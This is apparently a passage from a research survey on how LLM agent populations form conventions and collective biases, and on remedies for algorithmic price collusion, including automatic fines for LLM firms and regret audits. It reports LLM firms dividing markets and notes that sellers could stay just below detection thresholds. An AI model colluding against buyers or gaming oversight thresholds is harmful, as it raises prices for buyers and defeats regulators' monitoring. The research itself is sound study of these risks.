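*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studies the simplest kind of convention, a shared name. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points, but does not mention that the agent belongs to a group.

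Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters agreed on a shared name with all four models tested. They took no more than about 15 group-wide rounds with every model except Llama 2. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

The researchers then reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Single agents with no history chose each letter about half the time, but groups mostly settled on M:

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
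|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Claude's result is weak evidence of a group bias, since fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The other three results are far too uneven to be due to chance.

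The bias comes from how agents react to their history. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent chose M when its partner chose Q, then switched to Q when its next partner chose M. It chooses M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an agent that treated them alike would choose Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 does so only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents choose M 56% of the time overall. M then produces more matches, and its lead grows because agents almost always repeat a name that has just matched. Testing single agents without a history can't detect this bias.

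### Committed minorities

The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment. Flint Ashery and her co-authors started each group in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Once this committed minority was large enough, everyone else switched.

In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority had to make up about 25% of the group to change its convention. For language models, this threshold ranged from 2% to 67% and depended on which letter the group was using. One committed agent among 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but moving one from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude groups, which had shown little bias between the letters, needed five committed agents to switch in either direction.

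For most of the models, the minority had to succeed within 30 rounds. A smaller minority might succeed with more time, so these numbers don't guarantee that a convention is safe from a minority just below the threshold.

### Forecasting which name wins

Since the bias depends on agents' histories, a forecast needs the model's response to every possible history. With two names and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 histories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tabulated the probability that each of four models would choose each name after each history, then used the tables to simulate large groups without calling the models again.

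For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with history $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with history $i$ has history $k$ after meeting one with history $j$, then

$$\dot x_k = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents whose history changes from $k$ to another, and the second counts agents whose history becomes $k$. This equation has no payoff terms, so payoffs matter only through their effect on the model's recorded choices. The forecaster still analyses it in the same way as the replicator equation. In most cases, either agreement on one word was stable and agreement on the other was not, or both were stable and the starting point lay in the basin of the word that eventually won.

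Small groups are less predictable because a few chance matches can decide the result. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups of three settled on the word favoured by large groups in 60% of runs. This rose to 72% for groups of 10, 98% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. Among other combinations of model and word pair, some became fully predictable with as few as two agents and others only at around 10,000.

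Group size can reverse the bias. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For two other word pairs, large Llama groups often never agreed. According to the equation, this is because neither form of agreement was properly stable.

### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game see only their partner's choice. Agents on a shared platform might see what everyone is doing, and a much simpler model then works. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless options, "k" or "z". They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' current choices and asked which option it would support. The agents had no memory, received no points and were not told to agree.

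Let $m$ be the share of the group supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, so that 0 is an even split and 1 or −1 is unanimity. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right].$$

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When β, called the majority force, is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, the agent always joins the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and went slightly against small majorities.

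Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option, so $m$ = 0.2. If β is 1.5, an agent that updates chooses that option 65% of the time, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.8, it does so only 58% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. On average,

$$\dot m = \tanh(\beta m) - m,$$

where one unit of time gives each agent one update on average. The group comes to rest where $m = \tanh(\beta m)$. If β is 1 or less, the only solution is an even split. Above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two stable solutions appear, one on each side. At β = 1.5 they are at $m$ = ±0.86, which means that 93% of the group supports one option and 7% the other.

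### The link to Boltzmann learning

This is also the rest-point equation for Boltzmann learners in the coordination game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If an agent's partner is a random member of the group, the first option earns $(1+m)/2$ on average and the second earns $(1-m)/2$, so the first is ahead by $m$. A Boltzmann learner at temperature τ therefore has log-odds of $m/\tau$ for the first option. Under the majority-following rule, the log-odds are $2\beta m$. The two are equal when

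$$\beta = \frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

The threshold β = 1 thus corresponds to a temperature of 1/2, the critical temperature of that game, and β = 1.5 to a temperature of 1/3.

The match means that a forecaster can use the same rest points and stability test for language models and Q-learners. It does not mean that the language models are Q-learners, because they had no payoffs to learn from. The forecaster also has to measure β for a language model, whereas a Q-learner's temperature is set by its designer.

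### From one number to a group forecast

A value of β above 1 gives a lasting majority, but unanimity requires a higher value. In a unanimous group, each agent that updates still picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. In a group of $N$ agents, this produces about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters, which is less than one only if β exceeds roughly $\tfrac12 \ln N$. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive the same threshold, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time needed to reach unanimity grows only logarithmically with group size above this threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold in practice never reaches unanimity.

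For most models, β falls as the group grows, so the forecaster has to measure it at the intended group size. The estimated largest group that could reach unanimity was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, and AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports the same range of limits.

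Estimating β makes it possible to forecast conventions without running the whole group. It takes only enough calls to the model to see how one agent responds to lists with different majorities. Running 1,000 agents for ten updates each takes 10,000 calls, and a reliable result needs several such runs.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured β this way for six models. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities almost perfectly at every group size. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. Itkin concludes that all three can agree in groups of any size, because β never falls to 1. DeepSeek agents can reach a large majority at any size, but not unanimity in groups of more than about 45, where $\tfrac12 \ln N$ exceeds 1.9. In those larger groups, the equation predicts that about 97% will support one option.

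β also depends on how the prompt presents the group's choices. When Itkin added the number of supporters of each option to GPT-4o's prompt, the model's β no longer fell with group size. Itkin attributes the usual fall to difficulty in reading a majority from a long list. But when De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked models for the most frequent letter in a sequence, accuracy did not fall sharply with length, even for models that followed majorities poorly. Perhaps models count less reliably when asked for an opinion than when asked to count. A β measured with lists may therefore be too low for agents that see totals.

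### Adding a preference

The majority force can't predict which option wins. From an even split, the equation favours neither side. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia deliberately removed preferences by swapping the options' names at random, but real options have meanings, and models prefer some to others.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add a second number, the bias $h$:

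$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[1 + \tanh(\beta(m+h))\right].$$

A bias of 0.1 has the same effect as an extra lead of 10 percentage points for the first option. From an even start, the group tends towards the option it prefers. But if β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, a group that starts with a large majority for the other option stays there. The limit is

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta} - \tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta},$$

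where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This gives 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.27 at β = 2. The stag hunt fits the same formula. Its payoffs correspond to a bias of one third towards hare, and the formula then gives the temperature of about 0.32 at which the stag convention disappears.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted both numbers for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell within the limit. They then tested 20 pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of agents supporting the option the model disfavoured. The formula separated the groups that stayed with that option from those that returned to the model's preferred one.

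The two numbers also predict how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. With $z$ stubborn agents per ordinary agent, all supporting the first option, the majority that the agents see settles where

$$m = \tanh(\beta(m+h)) + z(1-m).$$

With β = 2 and no bias, a group of 100 that supports the second option switches once there are about 19 stubborn agents. A bias of 0.1 towards the first option lowers this threshold to 11, and the same bias towards the second raises it to about 28. The naming game showed a similar difference between strong and weak conventions. In experiments with groups of 50, the measured thresholds followed the predictions well on average, though individual results varied. Where both conventions were stable, the group kept the new one after the stubborn agents left.

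### Mixed groups and competing goals

All these forecasts are for groups that run on a single model, and the studies of majority-following did not test mixed groups. If each model reacted only to the overall split, a forecaster could average the models' response curves. Near an even split, a group with equal numbers of agents at β = 3 and β = 0.5 would then behave like one at β = 1.75 and move towards agreement. However, in the four-company pricing experiment, results from markets with two models did not reliably predict the results from the market with all four.

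A forecast made for two options may not hold when there are many. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could agree on a number. The agents did not reliably reach a valid agreement, even when they had no preference and there were no saboteurs, and larger groups did worse.

Goals can also change the result. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible when all agents benefit from matching, as in the naming game. But *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) gave agents competing incentives and found that open models mostly failed to agree unless they could communicate with the whole group. With only local communication, most of these models formed groups no larger than random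 choice would have produced, and some formed smaller ones. A β measured without goals or rewards would therefore probably overstate agreement among agents with competing incentives.

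## Changing the learning rule or the market to prevent predicted collusion

A forecast that traces high prices to a feature of the programs or the market also shows what to change. If memoryless programs collude because they update only the estimate for the price they charge, making them update all estimates equally fast or reprice at different times should stop them. If programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts, a designer can try to remove the punishment. Conjeaud and colleagues favour restricting the data programs may use, because collusion between sellers who reprice at different times depends strongly on what each program bases its price on.

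### Learning rules that abandon inferior prices

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define a class of programs that end up competing whenever they face each other. An action is δ-dominated if some other action would have earned more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A domination-avoiding program learns to almost never play such actions. Formally, for any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the program eventually plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of its rounds.

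The epsilon-greedy learners in the shared-pool game fail this test because they can continue to invest most of the time, even though keeping the money always earns more.

Nisan and Zerah prove that domination-avoiding programs abandon every action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the best reply to the highest listed price, 1.97, is about 1.68. Any price above 1.68 therefore earns less than 1.68 would, whatever the rival charges, and both programs learn to avoid those higher prices. The best reply to 1.68 is about 1.56, and to 1.56 about 1.51, so the highest surviving price keeps falling towards the competitive level of 1.47.

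For two identical sellers in a market of this type, only prices within two steps of the competitive price on the list survive. With Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices, the sellers could still charge up to 1.54 and reach a collusion index of about 0.25. Spacing the listed prices more closely would keep the surviving prices closer to the competitive price. The theorem doesn't limit how long this process takes, but two standard algorithms of this class reached the competitive price in simulations of a million rounds.

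The class includes:

- fictitious play, which always makes the best reply to the rival's past behaviour
- mean-based algorithms, which avoid actions whose average past reward is clearly below another's (Exp3 is one)
- multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well, even if its learning rate shrinks over time
- algorithms with vanishing swap regret, a property explained below under the audit
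- versions of all these that run a separate copy for each remembered situation.

Memory alone therefore does not prevent competition. Calvano and colleagues' programs fall outside the class because they also value future profits, so they can learn to forgo a price cut that would raise profit now but reduce it by more later. Learning theory often uses a weaker guarantee, that a program earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have, but this does not ensure competition. Nisan and Zerah construct a market in which two programs with that guarantee keep prices arbitrarily high.

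A software supplier could adopt such an algorithm now, and a single seller might want it too, since Exp3 earned more than Q-learning in simulations by den Boer and his co-authors. But the theorem requires both sellers to use domination-avoiding programs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market where a seller can lead any mean-based rival to prices above equilibrium for a substantial share of the time, and both then earn more. A firm that knows its rival's algorithm would have good reason to switch to a program that leads the rival to higher prices.

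### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, leave the Q-learning rule in place and change the reward it learns from:

$$r^{\text{shaped}} = r - \lambda D, \qquad D = \tfrac12\sum_p \left|P(p \mid \text{rival priced low}) - P(p \mid \text{rival priced high})\right|.$$

Here $D$ measures how much the program's pricing depends on whether its rival has just charged a low price, meaning one below the rival's recent median. If a program prices high 90% of the time after a high price and 20% of the time after a low one, $D$ is 0.7. With λ = 0.2 and profits measured in units of monopoly profit, the deduction lowers the program's reward by 0.14 in every round. The seller pays no money, because the deduction exists only inside the learning process.

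In the second part of the method, each program also learns every 100 rounds from five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rivals and they do not retaliate.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, the average collusion index fell from 0.88 to 0.003 at λ = 0.2 but hardly changed at λ = 0.05. Used alone, the penalty reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences had almost no effect. With three sellers, λ had to rise to 0.5 to bring the index close to zero.

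Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a large enough penalty leaves two sellers with no stable outcome that relies on punishment. The proof has a gap because it compares complete strategies, whereas a Q-learner compares one price at a time. The penalty depends on the program's overall behaviour, so at any given moment it is the same for every price and does not change which one looks best. The theorem also requires a penalty at least as large as the full range of possible profits, about one monopoly profit in this market, but the simulations used at most half that. The case for the remedy therefore rests on the simulations.

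The penalty can also miss collusive programs and fall on competitive ones. A program that always charges the monopoly price never retaliates and so incurs no penalty, which is why the invented experiences are needed. A competitive program that makes the best reply to its rival's last price would incur the penalty whenever that price varied, because the best reply is 1.68 to a price of 1.97 but 1.47 to a price of 1.47.

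The fall in the index means about 31% less profit for the sellers. To invent the experiences, the designer must also know what an undercutting seller would earn, which requires knowing the demand curve. No pair of firms would choose this method, so a regulator would have to impose it on software suppliers and inspect their code.

An online marketplace can try to prevent collusion without changing the sellers' software by choosing which seller to show buyers. Sivachandran and Paleja trained programs under an existing proposed rule that bases prominence on current prices, then tested them in the ordinary market. The index was 0.07, or 0.04 for programs trained under a rule that also considered past prices.

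### Taxing the harm to others

Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, derives a remedy directly from the replicator equation. Each firm's program chooses among pricing rules by Cross learning, and the firm pays a tax that depends on the rule it uses:

$$T_i = -\left(\frac{\partial \Pi_{\text{rival}}}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the probability that the firm uses rule $i$, $\Pi_{\text{rival}}$ is the rival's expected profit and $U$ is the welfare of everyone else, mainly buyers. The tax equals the harm that the firm's choice currently does to others, minus any benefit. Each program then learns as if it were maximising total welfare.

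Norman's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which every dollar of profit above the competitive level comes from buyers. In addition, society loses half as much again because some buyers no longer buy. The tax then equals the firm's own profit plus that loss. For a single round, it works out as follows:

| Own price, rival's price | Profit | Loss to society | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
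| High, high | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Low, high | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| High, low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Low, low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The low price is still better whatever the rival does, but both firms are now better off when both price low than when both price high, so a threat to return to low prices no longer deters either firm. The authority could pay each firm a fixed 0.2 per round to restore its competitive profit without changing these incentives.

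Norman let pairs of Cross learners choose among the 16 memory-one strategies, in 100 runs of 50,000 steps. Without the tax, almost all learned grim trigger. With it, they mostly learned to always undercut, and the chance that both learners in a pair chose grim trigger was 1.2%.

The main attraction of the scheme is that the authority would not need to know each firm's private costs and benefits. But it would need to know how every pair of pricing rules affects profits and buyers, and the probability that each firm currently uses each rule. Prices alone do not reveal those probabilities. Norman suggests a platform to which firms submit their strategies, as advertisers do in some online auctions. Since the tax takes at least the whole profit, firms would have a strong reason to misreport their strategies or sell elsewhere.

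The guarantee that firms reach the efficient outcome from any mixed starting point also requires total welfare to be concave in the firms' choices, meaning that a mixture of pricing rules is at least as good as the weighted average of the extremes. Norman finds this plausible because programs may collude more easily with copies of themselves, but variety among language models did not reliably reduce collusion. Even Norman's simulation does not strictly satisfy the condition, because the loss to society depends on how the two firms' strategies interact. The theorem also does not cover programs that never stop exploring.

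### Public rules with automatic fines

None of these methods suits a language model whose weights stay fixed. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, instead put the rules in the market. Two language-model firms, with unit costs of 40 and 50, decide how much of each of two goods to produce. Each firm is cheaper at making a different good. The researchers looked for market division, in which each firm concentrates on one good, and compared three conditions:

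- no rules
- a written prohibition of collusion in the prompt
- a "governance graph", a public file that lists each firm's possible standings (active, warned, fined, suspended or credited) and what moves a firm from one to another.

In the third condition, a program with no language model checks output and market shares for suspicious patterns and applies the listed penalties. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and firms can earn back good standing. A self-interested firm should comply if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least the gain from colluding. For example, if collusion adds 1,000 per round and the detector catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least 2,000.

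Each condition had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs:

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of market division (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced market division in all six combinations of models. The prohibition had no reliable effect, and with GPT-5 Mini the average severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In the price-setting experiment described earlier, an instruction to avoid collusion led two GPT-5 Mini sellers to lower their prices almost to cost, so the effect of a written rule is hard to predict even for a single model.

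The threat of fines alone was not enough. The system issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one penalty.

It is also doubtful that the market division harmed buyers. In the earlier experiment by Ryan Lin and co-authors that this one replicates, one firm in a market often settled on selling about 80 units and the other about 5. With the demand curve used here, that gives a price of 57.5, which is below the competitive price of 63.3. Two firms that shared each market equally but both cut output would raise prices and still get the lowest severity score. The experiment is better evidence that automatic penalties change language models' behaviour than that the penalties lower prices.

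A marketplace that sees every sale and controls payments could run such a system. Sellers' profits were 16% lower with the rules than without them, partly because of the fines, so sellers would gain by moving to a marketplace without them. They could also learn to stay just below the published thresholds, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

### Auditing the prices a seller has charged

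Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that needs neither the source code nor the strategy that a strategy graph requires. For each price the seller charged, the auditor asks how much more it would have earned by charging the best alternative in exactly those rounds. The total is the seller's swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret:

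$$R(c) = \sum_p \max_q \frac1T \sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\big[(q-c)\,x_t(q) - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\big],$$

where $c$ is the seller's unit cost, $T$ is the number of rounds and $x_t(q)$ is what it would have sold at price $q$ in round $t$. The auditor estimates those hypothetical sales from rounds in which the program happened to try other prices. A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one plausible cost.

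Grouping rounds by price lets sellers use legitimate information. A hotel that charges more on weekdays because demand is higher can pass if each price is close to the best one for the days it applies to.

If every seller has low regret at its true cost, the market is close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, in which no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices with another. A pass for one seller certifies much less:

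- It covers the prices that the seller actually charged, and not what its program might do later or against another rival.
- It says nothing about the rival. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a seller that commits to a high price while its rival makes the best reply. Both may earn more than under competition, but only the first would fail.
- It depends on the assumed cost. In a test by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, against 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, it would pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

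A failure does not prove collusion either, since a seller that simply prices badly also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because any seller can use a readily available algorithm with vanishing swap regret, regardless of what its rivals do.

The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a seller uses ten prices between 0 and 1, each at least 5% of the time, and the auditor wants to be 95% sure of telling a regret of 0.05 from one of 0.1. The formula in the 2025 version guarantees a reliable result after about 290 million rounds, or nine years at one price per second. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but a pass mark of 0.05 would still miss the Q-learners in the test.

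A regulator could make the audit compulsory, and a marketplace could require it for the software it recommends. Firms would gain by exaggerating their costs, so Hartline and colleagues suggest that suppliers record the costs sellers enter and that regulators investigate which are reasonable.

### The legal position in 2026

The main US law against cartels, the Sherman Act, does not prohibit high prices unless firms agreed to them. As Hartline, Long and Zhang recount, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful", and a 2015 judgment took the same view. Courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices only if there is further evidence that the firms did not set them independently. A remedy is also difficult to design, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react when it sets prices.

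In the best-known US case, the Department of Justice sued the rent-setting software supplier RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. California and New York enacted laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and a bill was introduced in Congress the same year.

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) criticises these measures for trying to suppress all implicit communication between programs. It proves that in some games, programs that make full use of what they observe cannot avoid generating information valuable to each other, so a strict ban could exclude programs that compete. The theorem does not show that this happens in every pricing market, and a ban on pooling confidential data could be much narrower.

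Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. The Court of Justice held in 1975 that firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In 1993 it added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Two programs learning separately could be such an explanation, so high prices alone would probably not establish an infringement.
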